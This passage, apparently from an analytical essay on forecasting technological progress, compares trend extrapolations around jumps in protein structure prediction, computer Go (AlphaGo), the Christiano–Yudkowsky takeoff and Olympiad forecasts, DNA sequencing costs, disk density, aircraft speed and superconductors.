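Protein complexes are the most useful comparison. A forecaster at the end of 2022 could compare them with single proteins, an almost ideal analogous case because it involved the same kind of molecule, closely related programs and the same contest. Single proteins had made a jump in 2018 and a bigger one in 2020. Complexes made their jump in 2022 but had not made a second one two years later, when Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that things "seem to have stalled". The accuracy of predicted contacts between the proteins averaged around 0.8 out of 1, and the small rise since 2022 may partly reflect easier targets. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* is slightly more positive, reporting a moderate overall improvement, but even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the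 targets to high accuracy.

Forecasts about who would win did no better. Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021) asked users of the forecasting site about CASP15. They gave Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, a 90 percent chance, but no Alphabet company won. An essay submitted to Metaculus before the contest had put the chance at 40 percent, mainly because its writer doubted that DeepMind would enter, a reason that a forecaster could not have found in any trend in accuracy.

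RNA is a molecule related to DNA, and many RNAs fold into complicated shapes as proteins do. CASP added RNA targets in 2022 in the hope that the methods that had worked for proteins would also work for RNA. In 2024, the best deep learning entries were still no better than traditional ones on 42 targets, and scores had not visibly improved since 2022. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is that there are too few examples to learn from. The public database of structures released 116 entries containing only RNA in 2024. It added 15,436 structures of all kinds in 2020, most of which contain proteins, according to the Metaculus essay.

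A shortage of data was also one of AlQuraishi's reasons for caution about single proteins in 2018. A better design later overcame that shortage with existing data, but no design has done so for RNA so far. Checking that two cases share an apparent bottleneck is therefore not enough, because forecasters can misjudge how severe a bottleneck is until somebody overcomes it.

Work on small molecules tests the data explanation more directly. At CASP16, AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, placed half of them within about 1 ångström of their measured positions, although the targets were relatively easy and predictions of binding strength were poor. In September 2026 Inc. Russia reported that five drug companies had helped train OpenFold3, an open counterpart of AlphaFold 3, on 20,167 of their private structures. The share of highly accurate predictions on 1,056 test structures rose from about a third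 to more than half. One participant estimates that the public database may hold only about 10,000 comparable structures, which would mean the companies roughly tripled the supply. The study has not passed peer review, and outsiders cannot freely test the model. If the result holds up, it suggests that progress on this task will depend heavily on how fast data accumulate, which a forecaster can estimate separately.

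Developers claim other large gains since CASP16. Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that designs drugs, said in February 2026 that its system more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test with small molecules. Biohub (2026), a research organisation, says its open model ESMFold2 leads on standard tests of predicting how proteins bind to each other and how antibodies bind to their targets. Both were announcing their own products, and neither result came from a blind contest.

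After CASP16, Kryshtafovych and colleagues forecast that progress would resume, some of it by the next round, through more data, better algorithms and combinations of deep learning with older physics-based methods. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describe the results of a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin at CASP17, held in Rome in late 2026. The team ran several prediction programs, selected among their results, and won first places, including for complexes and for those involving antibodies. Because a first place shows only that a team beat its rivals, the forecast of renewed progress remains untested until accuracy scores can be compared with those of 2024.

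## Was AlphaGo ahead of its trend, and what should that have taught forecasters?

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Computer Go already had a record going back decades, so forecasters can compare these wins with the earlier trend. Reasonable estimates of their timing range from roughly on time to about eleven years early.

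### Stones and Elo points

Go players measure the gap in strength between two players by the number of extra stones the weaker one needs on the board at the start to make the game even. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* uses this scale to trace the programs' progress. Amateur ranks follow the same scale, with each rank worth roughly one stone. The kyu ranks count down from about 30 for a beginner to 1, and the dan ranks then count up from 1 to about 7. Professional dan ranks are much closer together.

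Elo ratings are calculated from game results. A player *D* points ahead has odds of 10^(*D*/400) to 1 of winning, so a lead of 200 points means winning about 76 percent of games, and a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one. DeepMind treated one stone as worth 230 points, or a 79 percent chance of winning.

Elo ratings can use a chain of opponents to compare players who have never met, but small errors in the comparisons along the chain add up. The strongest AlphaGo program ended up about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. Taken literally, that gap means odds of 100 million to one in AlphaGo's favor, which nobody could check by playing games.

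### The record before AlphaGo

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. The early data are poor because programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. In the Ing Challenge, where the best program played strong teenagers each year until 2000, programs improved by a little under a stone a year, but very unevenly. The handicap they needed fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, and at another point did not change for three years. A forecaster who had only a few years of those results could have found almost any rate of improvement.

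The steady average also hides a change of method. According to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, progress had slowed by 2006, and faster processors hardly helped because the best algorithms did not scale. That year researchers published the method now called Monte Carlo tree search. A program using it plays many quick games from the current position to the end and concentrates on the moves that win most often. More computing power lets it play more of these games and so choose better moves. *Trends and Observations in Computer Go* describes this as the first time a Go program's strength grew with its hardware.

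Grace estimates that hardware supplied about half of the progress in Go. The tests behind that estimate used tree-search programs from 2008 and 2011, so they can't show what drove the gains of the 1980s and 1990s. Still, the rate of progress after tree search arrived in 2006 was similar to the old rate. Zen, a leading program, gained close to one dan a year on the KGS internet server between 2009 and 2013. A forecaster who discarded the old rate in 2006 because the method was new would have benefited little.

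By 2011 Zen had reached 5 dan on KGS in games with 15 seconds a move, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*. In 2012 it beat Masaki Takemiya, a top-ranked professional, first with a five-stone handicap and then with four stones. *The grand challenge of computer Go*, written before AlphaGo, says in its abstract that such programs were "beginning to challenge top professional players". That overstated their strength, since they still needed a handicap of about four stones, but at one stone a year the gap would have closed in about 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

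### Forecasts made before the match

The AlphaGo team wrote in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), looked for the forecasts behind such statements and found that opinion had been divided. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, had spoken of another decade or so, but Michael Bowling, an expert on game-playing programs, said in 2015 that superhuman Go would take five years at most.

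The most accurate forecast that Brundage reports came from Hiroshi Yamashita, who in 2011 predicted, by simply extending the trend in Go programs, that they would overtake the best humans in 2015. Brundage found this forecast after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, and other people may have made worse extrapolations that nobody remembers. Programs' best KGS rank also rose more slowly after 2011, so Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had extended the trend again in early 2015.

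A burst of new work then brought progress back to his line. Facebook's program darkforest gained two or three dan in a few months by using neural networks, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached about 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly also by using them. So neural networks were already speeding up computer Go before DeepMind published anything about AlphaGo.

Brundage also mentions that game AI experts, at a meeting about a year before the Fan Hui match was announced, generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. Their forecast had no date, but it was useful because it specified what would make progress depart from its old rate. Individuals, pairs or university groups had written most Go programs, while AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people and far more hardware. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing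 strength of computer Go programs* notes that programs at an event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors against Fan Hui.

### How far ahead was it?

AlphaGo combined tree search with two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to estimate who was winning. It learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, learned from self-play alone, starting with only the rules and some symmetries of the board.

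Google DeepMind (2017) published approximate ratings for the whole series, with Crazy Stone at about 1,900 for comparison. *Truth From Zero* (2017) gives AlphaGo Zero's rating more exactly as 5,185, over 1,500 points above the best human. The table uses rough figures for the 2012 level (1,900) and the old rate of improvement (200 points a year).

| Version | Rating | Years of progress at the old rate | Years since 2012 | Years ahead |
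| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Fan, 2015 | 3,100 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| AlphaGo Lee, 2016 | 3,700 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| AlphaGo Master, 2017 | 4,800 | 14.5 | 5 | 9.5 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 5,185 | 16.4 | 5 | 11.4 |

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was only about three years ahead of the trend. Most of the lead came over the next two years, when DeepMind's programs gained about 1,000 rating points a year, five times the earlier rate. AI Impacts calls an advance a discontinuity if it is at least ten years ahead of the trend. AlphaGo meets that standard only if the whole series of programs counts as one advance.

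These ratings also provide a small test of which record to use. In March 2016 AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,700, which was 600 points above the version of five months earlier. The old rate of improvement would have put the best program at about 4,020 in October 2017, which was 1,170 points too low. The new rate of 120 points a month would have put it at 5,980, which was 800 too high. Averaging the two forecasts would have come within 200 points of the result, but a forecaster in 2016 had no reason to choose equal weights. If self-play ratings exaggerate the later gains, the old rate's forecast was somewhat closer than these figures suggest and the new rate's was somewhat further off.

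In September 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated how far AlphaGo was ahead of trend, in an online discussion that he, Cotra and Yudkowsky later published. He first measured progress in handicap stones. Programs had reached 4 or 5 dan by 2012, and the AlphaGo that played Fan Hui about four years later was four or five stones stronger, with one of those stones due to extra hardware. He considered that almost exactly on trend. AlphaGo Zero (he calls it AlphaZero, but the graph he cites is of AlphaGo Zero) added about eight stones, of which he attributed about three to hardware. He thought this put DeepMind perhaps five or six years ahead.

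Two hours later he redid the calculation in Elo. At 200 points a year, a gap of 3,200 points is 16 years of progress. It had taken five, so the lead was 11 years. He subtracted at least two years for the hardware used during games, and some more because self-play tends to overstate differences between very strong programs, which left seven to nine years. In a later edit he settled on 10, twice what he had been willing to grant at the start.

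Different inputs would change the estimate further. If one stone equals 230 points and programs gained one stone a year, the old rate was 230 points a year, and the lead before corrections falls from 11 years to 9. The hardware correction is just as uncertain. Brundage notes that hardware alone moved AlphaGo's 2015 rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000. That range equals at least four years of progress at the old rate, more than AlphaGo Fan's entire lead. He concluded that AlphaGo was probably better than earlier programs on equal hardware, but that nobody could tell by how much.

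### Did the measure make the jump look small?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for years that AI might improve very abruptly, objected to measuring progress in stones. He wrote that Elo was the obvious measure, and that somebody might have searched through alternatives after the event until one made AlphaGo look predictable. He asked what the history of chess programs would look like if measured in pawn handicaps. He also doubted that programs had been 5 dan in 2012, since the tests might have used unusual conditions. Zen's fast games on KGS give that doubt some support.

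*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute, illustrates the general worry with an imagined AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, though researchers can measure it only vaguely. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper. When it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Later somebody finds the right scale and shows that progress was perfectly regular, too late to be much help to anyone who had to forecast it.

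Christiano replied that his graph of Go progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Grace's report, which he had linked to, is dated December 2013 and was published by Yudkowsky's own institute. The graph's trend line was therefore not fitted to AlphaGo's results. Christiano added that by "stone" he just meant a fixed number of Elo points.

This shows that the measure wasn't invented afterwards, but the choice of measure still mattered a great deal. Zen's four-stone win in 2012 suggests that programs would match the best humans in about 2016. In Elo, the best humans were rated a little under 3,700, about 1,750 points above the 2012 programs. At 200 points a year, the programs would have caught up in about 2021. AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol was therefore roughly on schedule in stones and about five years early in Elo. The two scales give different dates because the best professionals are close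 together in stones but can still beat one another reliably. By the Elo calculation, Coulom's forecast of a decade looks like a fairly ordinary extrapolation with some caution added.

Forecasters can protect themselves by naming the measure and the threshold before the result is known. Yamashita had done this, at least for the crossover. Nobody seems to have forecast how far above human level the best program would be two years later, which is what the old trend got most wrong.

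### Well-funded industries and new mechanisms

Christiano and Yudkowsky cared about Go mainly as evidence about how AI in general would develop. Christiano expects gradual progress wherever a technology is valuable, because it attracts money and people, and most of the easy improvements are found early. He expects big jumps mostly in neglected areas. He thinks Go was one of these, and that DeepMind could make rapid progress because there had been so little investment before.

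Chess is the natural comparison because programmers worked on it much harder than on Go. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that Elo ratings rose in a straight line, with no jump equal to ten or more years of progress. The largest, in 2008, was equal to four years and was partly an artefact of measurement. Grace found that the rating list switched to faster computers at the same time as a strong new program took the lead, and that the switch raised the average program's rating by 120 points, more than two years of progress at the usual 50 points a year. Other lists, which kept the same hardware, also show a jump at about that time, so the new program was a real advance too.

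Christiano's rule also covers inventions that later became important. The Wright brothers' aeroplane surprised many people, but it was nearly useless until others had improved it, and by then aviation was turning into an industry. He forecasts something similar for AI. World output should double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, so people would see fast growth before extreme growth. According to the summary of the dispute, he gives a more abrupt course a probability of about one in three.

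Yudkowsky thinks that such regularities last only as long as the same kind of process produces them. The Wright brothers succeeded by building the first aeroplane that worked, not by enlarging one that almost flew. Yudkowsky argues that someone with 95 percent of the technology for a self-copying artificial bacterium does not get even 10 percent of its effect. World output grows smoothly because it is the sum of countless separate activities, each of which depends on many others, so its smoothness is weak evidence of what a single new machine can do. He cites nuclear weapons as a precedent, which Christiano regards as the most extreme case in history.

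AlphaGo fits Christiano's account, because it was a jump in a small, poorly funded field, and also Yudkowsky's, because it came from a new mechanism. But the size of the field is debatable. AlphaGo belonged both to computer Go, which was a hobby for most of its programmers, and to deep learning, which was already attracting large companies in 2015. A forecaster who looked only at the Go community would have missed the money that was about to arrive, so Christiano's rule is hard to apply until someone says which field's spending counts.

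The summary calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", in which each side answers an analogy with another one. Setting rules in advance for choosing the cases would help. Still, the two men disagree about something that could be tested by comparing fields with different levels of funding. If large jumps were as common in heavily funded fields as in neglected ones, Christiano's rule would be wrong.

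### When should a mechanism displace a base rate?

A few days later, two other researchers debated the logic of the dispute in a discussion that Christiano, Ngo and colleagues published. Rohin Shah defended starting from the record of technology in general. He argued that if discoveries with an immediate large effect are very rare across many fields, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows it. Forecasters should expect that reason to hold in the next field too, until something specific suggests otherwise. Shah supposed that one technology in twenty had the unusual property, so he started at a probability of about 5 percent, and he saw no detail about AI that should move him far from it.

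Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, accepted that such a hidden reason could exist but doubted that it should count for much. He says that someone who walks into a bookshop shouldn't doubt that it will have their book just because most shops don't sell books. Once you know what kind of shop it is, "the base rate just goes out the window". He also imagines a person in 1800 who learns that new physics will make it possible to build bombs that can destroy a city. To judge whether such a bomb would also destroy the Earth, that person would have to learn about the physics, because the sizes of past ships and buildings would be almost no help.

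The bookshop example is weaker than it looks, because the customer is still using a base rate. Switching from the class of all shops to the class of bookshops, which everyone knows a good deal about, is ordinary good practice. The bomb is the harder case because there was no narrower class to switch to. Shah agreed that "entirely new physics" would be a reason to move away from 5 percent, though he would not have abandoned the reference class completely.

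Bayes' rule shows how strong knowledge of a mechanism has to be to outweigh a low starting probability. Suppose a forecaster starts at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19, and then learns a fact about the new technology that is ten times as common among technologies that jump as among those that don't. The odds become 10 to 19, or a probability of about 34 percent. A fact that is twice as common raises the probability only to 9.5 percent. In effect, Bensinger argues that the right facts about intelligence can outweigh the starting probability, and Shah argues that nobody had yet produced such a fact. Shah identified their main disagreement as whether general intelligence differs in kind from what neural networks already do.

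Two useful facts of this sort were available about Go by the end of 2015. Neural networks had just raised one program by two or three ranks in a few months, and tree search was known to improve with more hardware, which a large company could easily buy. Either fact was a good reason to expect programs to improve by more than one stone in the next year, though the two together would not have led a forecaster to expect AlphaGo Zero.

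### The Olympiad forecasts

The two sides wanted a test, and had trouble finding a question on which they clearly disagreed and which would resolve soon. In November 2021 they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms in early 2022:

| Forecast | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
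| --- | --- | --- |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at an Olympiad in 2022–2025 | 8 percent | At least 16 percent |
| AI solves the hardest problem at one of them | 4 percent | None given |

The AI had to exist before the Olympiad and work within the contest's time limits. The forecasts took most of their conditions from an existing challenge, but Yudkowsky dropped its requirement that the developers publish the program beforehand. He worded his forecast as the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. The hardest problem was normally number six, or number three for certain combinations of topics. Christiano later treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16 percent. According to the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he would concede regardless of whether the AI worked in ordinary language or a formal one.

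Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that no AI had yet reached gold. That July, OpenAI announced in a statement, which Willison reproduces, that an experimental model had scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The market resolved to yes, which Christiano confirmed, according to a comment under his post. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* adds that the model could not solve problem six, so the result does not support the prediction that AI would solve the hardest problem.

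Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice Christiano's probability, so he gained what Christiano calls one bit of credit. Someone who had trusted the two equally would now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. That shift is probably too large, since Christiano warned that neither of them had thought about the question carefully. One commenter suggested changing the weights by only about 5 percent. Both men had thought the event unlikely, while traders on the prediction market put it at 40 to 58 percent in early 2022. Even 40 percent is more than twice Yudkowsky's probability, so the traders beat him by more than he beat Christiano.

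Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal would lead him to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to perhaps 40, and of an abrupt takeoff from 30 percent to perhaps 50. He also said he would learn little from the result about trend extrapolation, because machine theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, and little about crowded fields, because few people had invested in it. That is a fair point, and he made it before he lost. But it means that the Olympiad result, like Go, was a surprise in a neglected area, which his rule already allows for.

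It takes many questions to show which of two forecasts this close together is more accurate. If 16 percent were the right figure on every question and Christiano always said 8, each question would yield an average of about 0.05 bits of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. Evidence of twenty to one would take nearly ninety independent questions.

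## What happened after jumps in other technologies?

The records of AlphaFold and AlphaGo cover only a few years after their first jumps, so we can't use them to test a ten-year forecast. Longer records exist for the cost of DNA sequencing, the storage density of hard disks, the speed of aircraft and the temperature at which materials superconduct. Progress in all four sped up sharply at some point.

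Each forecast in the table starts from the latest value available two years after the break. The old-rate forecast extends the pace from before the break, and the new-rate forecast extends the average pace over the two years after it, excluding the jump itself. Disk density had no single jump, so its break is set at 1998, when a fast period began. The forecasts change cost and density by a fixed percentage each year, and speed and temperature by a fixed amount.

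| Measure and date of forecast | Years ahead | Old rate | Early new rate | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of a human genome, April 2010 | 5 | $3,750 | $2.60 | $4,211 |
| | 10 | $450 | $0.0002 | About $700 |
| Disk density as a multiple of its 2000 level | 5 | 9 | 39 | 12 |
| | 10 | 80 | 1,500 | 47 |
| Aircraft speed record, March 1958 (mph) | 5 | 1,290 | 1,400 | 1,666 |
| | 10 | 1,370 | 1,580 | 2,070 |
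| Warmest superconductor at normal pressure, 1989 (kelvin) | 5 | 127 | 205 | About 134 |
| | 10 | 129 | 285 | About 138 |

The rate of progress before the jump was a better guide to later progress for genomes, disks and superconductors, while the rate just after the jump was better for aircraft. Forecasts based on the new rate could be far off. For genomes, extrapolating it gave a 2015 cost about 1,600 times too low.

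### DNA sequencing

Sequencing DNA means reading the order of its chemical letters. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) publishes a series of sequencing costs that starts in 2001. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, explains how the institute collected them from the laboratories it funds. Between September 2001 and October 2007, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $95.3 million to $7.1 million, or about 35 percent a year. The laboratories then moved to machines that read huge numbers of short fragments at once. By April 2008 the cost was $1.35 million, and over the next two years it fell by 85 percent a year, to $31,512.

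The size of the drop in DNA sequencing costs depends on the unit. In the year to October 2008, the cost of reading a million letters of DNA fell 104-fold, but the cost of a genome fell 21-fold. The new machines read DNA in shorter fragments, which are harder to piece together, so NHGRI assumed that each letter had to be read 30 times for a usable genome, up from six. NHGRI's series also left out the new machines until January 2008, although they had appeared earlier, so costs in laboratories probably fell more gradually than the graph shows.

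In 2010 some genomics researchers expected the cost of sequencing to keep halving every five months until the middle of the decade. At that rate, sequencing a genome would have cost about $8 by April 2015. But the fast fall was nearly over by January 2012, when the cost was $7,666, and over the next three years it only halved. Illumina had come to dominate sequencing machine manufacturing by then, and NHGRI stopped recording figures for two rival machines at the start of 2013. The slowdown began at about the same time, though the cost series can't show whether weaker competition caused it.

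Then the cost dropped from $4,211 to $1,363 in a single quarter of 2015. According to Wetterstrand and LoTempio, the chemistry had hardly changed, and the savings came from running many instruments in parallel. After that, the cost of reading a million letters was about 1.5 cents in July 2015 and still about 1.5 cents in November 2018. By 2022 it was about 0.6 cents, or roughly $540 a genome. (The chapter's own figures per genome seem to run about three quarters late from May 2016, so the later costs given here come from its figures per million letters.)

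The old rate came close in 2015 partly because of the choice of dates. One quarter later, the same forecast would have been two and a half times too high. Starting in 2010 also helped, because most of the fast fall had already happened. A forecaster who applied the old rate in April 2009 would have predicted $18,400 for April 2014, when the cost was $4,920. One who applied it in April 2008, straight after the jump, would have predicted about $161,000 for 2013, which was nearly thirty times too high.

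Over the whole period, the break looks much more like a level shift than a rate change, if the two or three very fast years after the new machines arrived are counted as part of the shift. The cost was about ten years ahead of the 2001–2007 trend in both April 2010 and April 2015, and about eight years ahead in May 2022.

The formula for weighting old and new gains would have done badly here. The eight quarterly falls in cost after April 2008 were so large, and varied so little compared with the change in pace, that the formula gives them about 98 percent of the weight and forecasts that sequencing a genome would cost about $3 in 2015. The formula corrects for luck in a short record, but this forecast fails because the new rate, though real, didn't last. A less noisy record would only have made the forecaster more confident.

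Computer chips were a reasonable comparison in 2010, because people in genomics already compared sequencing with Moore's law. They turned out to be a good guide to the pace of progress after the jump. If the cost had halved every two years from April 2010, a genome would have cost about $5,600 in 2015 and $985 in 2020, which is about as accurate as the old rate. But the same comparison is very inaccurate from an earlier starting point, because it doesn't predict the jump. *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* shows that a Moore's law pace from 2001 would have brought the cost down only to about $100,000 by 2022.

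### Hard-disk density

A hard disk stores bits as tiny magnetized regions, and its density is the number of bits on a square inch of surface. Lantz (2024), in *The Future of Tape*, gives these growth rates for disks on sale:

| Period | Growth a year |
| --- | --- |
| 1991–1998 | 55 percent |
| 1998–2002 | 108 percent |
| 2003–2009 | 39 percent |
| 2009–2018 | 7.6 percent |
| 2018–2023 | 2.6 percent |

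Mark Kryder, an engineer who later became chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate, made forecasts before and after the fast period. APS News' *Researchers Explore Alternatives for Future Data Storage* (1995) reports his view that density could reach 10 gigabits per square inch by 2001 if it kept growing about 60 percent a year, or 17-fold in six years. By Lantz's rates, density rose about 33-fold, so the forecast from the old record was about half the actual density.

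His later forecast went wrong in the other direction. Kryder and Kim (2009), in *After Hard Drives*, assumed that density would grow by about 40 percent a year, and concluded that a 2.5-inch drive with two disks would hold about 40 terabytes and cost about $40 in 2020. This was a fairly cautious reading of the record that did not extrapolate the boom. The assumed rate was almost exactly what the industry had achieved since 2003, and lower than the rate before the boom.

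By 2020 the largest drives held 18 terabytes on nine disks, according to StorageNewsletter's *SSDs at 30TB and More*. These 3.5-inch drives used larger disks than those in the forecast, but two of their disks still held only 4 terabytes, so the forecast was at least ten times too high. At 40 percent a year, density would have grown 40-fold in eleven years. At Lantz's rates it only doubled, so the forecast for density was about 20 times too high, while a forecast of no progress would have been off by a factor of two.

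The forecast itself is somewhat unclear. Zyga (2009), in *What Comes After Hard Drives?*, reports it as "more than 14 TB" for the same price. Zyga also says a typical drive then held 500 gigabytes and cost about $100. Growth of 40 percent a year from that drive would give about 20 terabytes. None of these versions is close to what manufacturers sold.

The forecast was clearly off within five years. The Register's *Kryder's law craps out* (2014) reported that 2.5-inch drives held 500 to 667 gigabytes on each disk, while the forecast required 20 terabytes a disk by 2020. Rosenthal (2016) gives two reasons to doubt that the delay was due to floods in Thailand, where much of the industry had its factories. The slowdown began in 2010, before the floods, and in 2014, two and a half years after them, storage cost more than seven times what the earlier trend implied.

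The main cause was a physical limit on shrinking bits. A disk stores each bit in a cluster of magnetic grains, and smaller bits need smaller grains. If the grains are too small, ordinary heat can flip them and erase the data. Engineers can prevent this by using a material that is harder to magnetize, but then the write head needs a stronger field, and Lantz says known materials could not provide one.

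An earlier forecast based on this limit had already proved wrong. *Seventy Years of Magnetic Disk Drive Technology* reports that the industry once widely expected disks to stall at 36 gigabits per square inch. Engineers changed how they shrank the components and then stood the magnetized regions on end instead of laying them flat, and disks passed 130 gigabits per square inch. People who remembered this in 2009 had a good reason to discount the next warning.

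By 2008, though, there was already a measurable sign of trouble, because products on sale were catching up with laboratory demonstrations. Lantz also gives growth rates for these demonstrations, which show what manufacturers may be able to sell later. From 2000 to 2008, demonstrated density improved by 34 percent a year, or about tenfold, while the density of products on sale rose about thirtyfold. The ratio of demonstrated density to density on sale therefore fell by about two thirds, and it could not keep falling indefinitely.

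A way round the limit existed, but it was late. Heat-assisted recording uses a laser to warm the disk for an instant, which makes a hard magnetic material easier to write on. Grochowski and Goglia (2016), in *The Magnetic Hard Disk Drive*, say that it was in development before 2004 and expected it in products from about 2020. Seagate was shipping such drives "on a limited basis" by then, and Lantz reports that it was shipping 30-terabyte drives in volume by early 2024. He expects 15 to 20 percent growth in density from the method, well short of the old pace. (Lantz develops magnetic tape, which competes with disks, so he has some reason to stress their difficulties.)

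Grochowski and Goglia forecast a 10 to 20 percent increase in density to 2020 and called this outlook conservative. If they meant the total increase, they were about right, since Lantz's rates give 22 percent over the four years. If they meant a yearly rate, as one of their graphs suggests, they expected too much even after watching six years of stagnation.

Chips were as natural a comparison for disks as for sequencing. Kryder's law, the popular name for the growth of disk density, was modelled on Moore's law. Moore's law also implies growth of about 40 percent a year, so a forecaster who applied it to disks in 2009 would have repeated Kryder and Kim's mistake. Forecasts based on Moore's law would have been within a factor of one and a half for genomes but about twenty times too high for disks.

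### The speed of aircraft and spacecraft

In March 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, raised the official speed record from 822 to 1,132 miles per hour. AI Impacts estimates that this was about 19 years ahead of the previous trend of 16 miles per hour a year. The record then rose to 1,207 miles per hour in December 1957. A forecaster in March 1958 would have had only this modest gain as evidence of the rate of progress after the jump.

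Two months later an American fighter reached 1,404 miles per hour. A forecaster who waited for that flight would have put the new rate at about 125 miles per hour a year and predicted 2,030 for 1963 and 2,650 for 1968, both much too high. The old rate, applied from the same point, gives 1,484 and 1,564, both of which are closer. So the result in the table depends on whether the forecaster made the calculation in March or in May.

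Supersonic aircraft improved faster than their predecessors for a while. The speed record rose by an average of about 54 miles per hour a year from March 1958 to 1976, when it reached 2,193 miles per hour. It then stood for decades. Air friction heats an aircraft severely at such speeds, and missiles and satellites had taken over much of the military work that would have justified the expense of going faster.

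Spaceflight shows that a forecast can depend heavily on which vehicles the curve includes. An object in low orbit travels at about 17,500 miles per hour. Someone in 1956 who extended the aircraft record by 16 miles per hour a year would have expected that speed in about a thousand years. A constant-percentage curve from the Wright brothers' 30 miles per hour in 1903 to the Fairey Delta 2 rises by about 7 percent a year and reaches orbital speed in 1996.

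The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957 on a version of the R-7 missile. Rockets had been improving on a separate and much steeper path than aeroplanes, which Grace argues an observer could have followed. A forecaster who treated each new kind of vehicle as continuing a single curve might have predicted the date more accurately, because they would have assumed that something would replace the aeroplane before it reached its limits.

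That assumption also makes the curve risky to use over longer periods. The 7 percent curve passes the speed of light in about 2150, which is physically impossible, but it fails well before then. Starting from the first crewed orbit in 1961, it predicts that astronauts would travel at about 35,000 miles per hour by 1971. The Apollo 10 crew reached about 24,800 miles per hour in 1969, and crewed spacecraft have not gone much faster since. A trip to the Moon and back needs roughly that speed, and nobody has paid to send people farther.

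### Superconductors

A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The effect was discovered in 1911 in mercury at 4.2 kelvin, a few degrees above absolute zero. Over the next 75 years, the highest temperature at which a material was known to superconduct rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year. Physicists developed a successful theory of superconductivity in 1957, and Grace notes that they thought it ruled out superconductivity much above 30 kelvin.

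In 1986 researchers found a ceramic containing copper and oxygen that superconducted at about 30 kelvin. This was barely above the temperature trend, but nobody had expected a material of that kind to superconduct so well. Others quickly tried related compounds. One reached over 90 kelvin in 1987, and another about 125 kelvin in 1988.

If the 1987 compound counts as the jump, the record rose by about 16 kelvin a year over the next two years. At that rate, a material would have superconducted at room temperature by 1999. If the rate includes the jump itself, the date moves up to about 1992. But a related mercury-based compound reached only about 134 kelvin in 1993, and refinements had added just a few degrees by the end of the decade. Researchers had tried the most promising members of the new family first, and the later ones offered much smaller gains.

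Even so, the record at normal pressure rose by about 1.3 kelvin a year from 1989 to 1999, roughly three times the rate before the jump. AI Impacts gives a new rate of 5.7 kelvin a year, but that is an average over later discoveries and includes some of the fastest years. Extrapolating at that rate from 125 kelvin in 1989 would have overestimated the 1999 record by more than 40 kelvin.

The result is closer if records set under high pressure count. Squeezing the mercury compound raised its limit to about 164 kelvin by 1994. The old rate's forecast for that year was 37 kelvin too low, and the early new rate's was 41 kelvin too high. By 1999 the old rate's forecast was clearly more accurate again.

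A second jump came in 2015, when a hydrogen sulphide compound superconducted at 203 kelvin. In 2019 a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen reached about 250 kelvin. Both needed more than a million times atmospheric pressure, so neither is useful for power cables. Both follow the older theory that people had once thought limited superconductors to about 30 kelvin. The slow progress before 1986 and the burst after it came from other families of materials, so neither could have helped anyone predict when this jump would come.

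### How reliable were the predicted limits?

Physical limits ended several of these fast periods, but forecasts based on such limits instead of trends have a mixed record. Engineers passed the expected limit of 36 gigabits on a disk, and physicists passed the expected limit of 30 kelvin. Zyga reports that Kryder and Kim, in their study, also expected flash memory, the main rival to disks, to stop improving before 2020. But by 2023 flash stored 2,150 gigabits per square inch and disks stored 1,260, according to Lantz.

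The limit on disks did hold, at least for a decade. It differed from the other predicted limits in the state of the alternatives in 2009. Upright recording was already on sale and had produced its gains, and heat-assisted recording had been in development for at least five years without reaching the market. A predicted limit deserves more weight when the people working on a way round it have little to show so far, and less when a working substitute already exists, as rockets did when the Fairey Delta 2 flew.

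### Why these cases don't give a success rate

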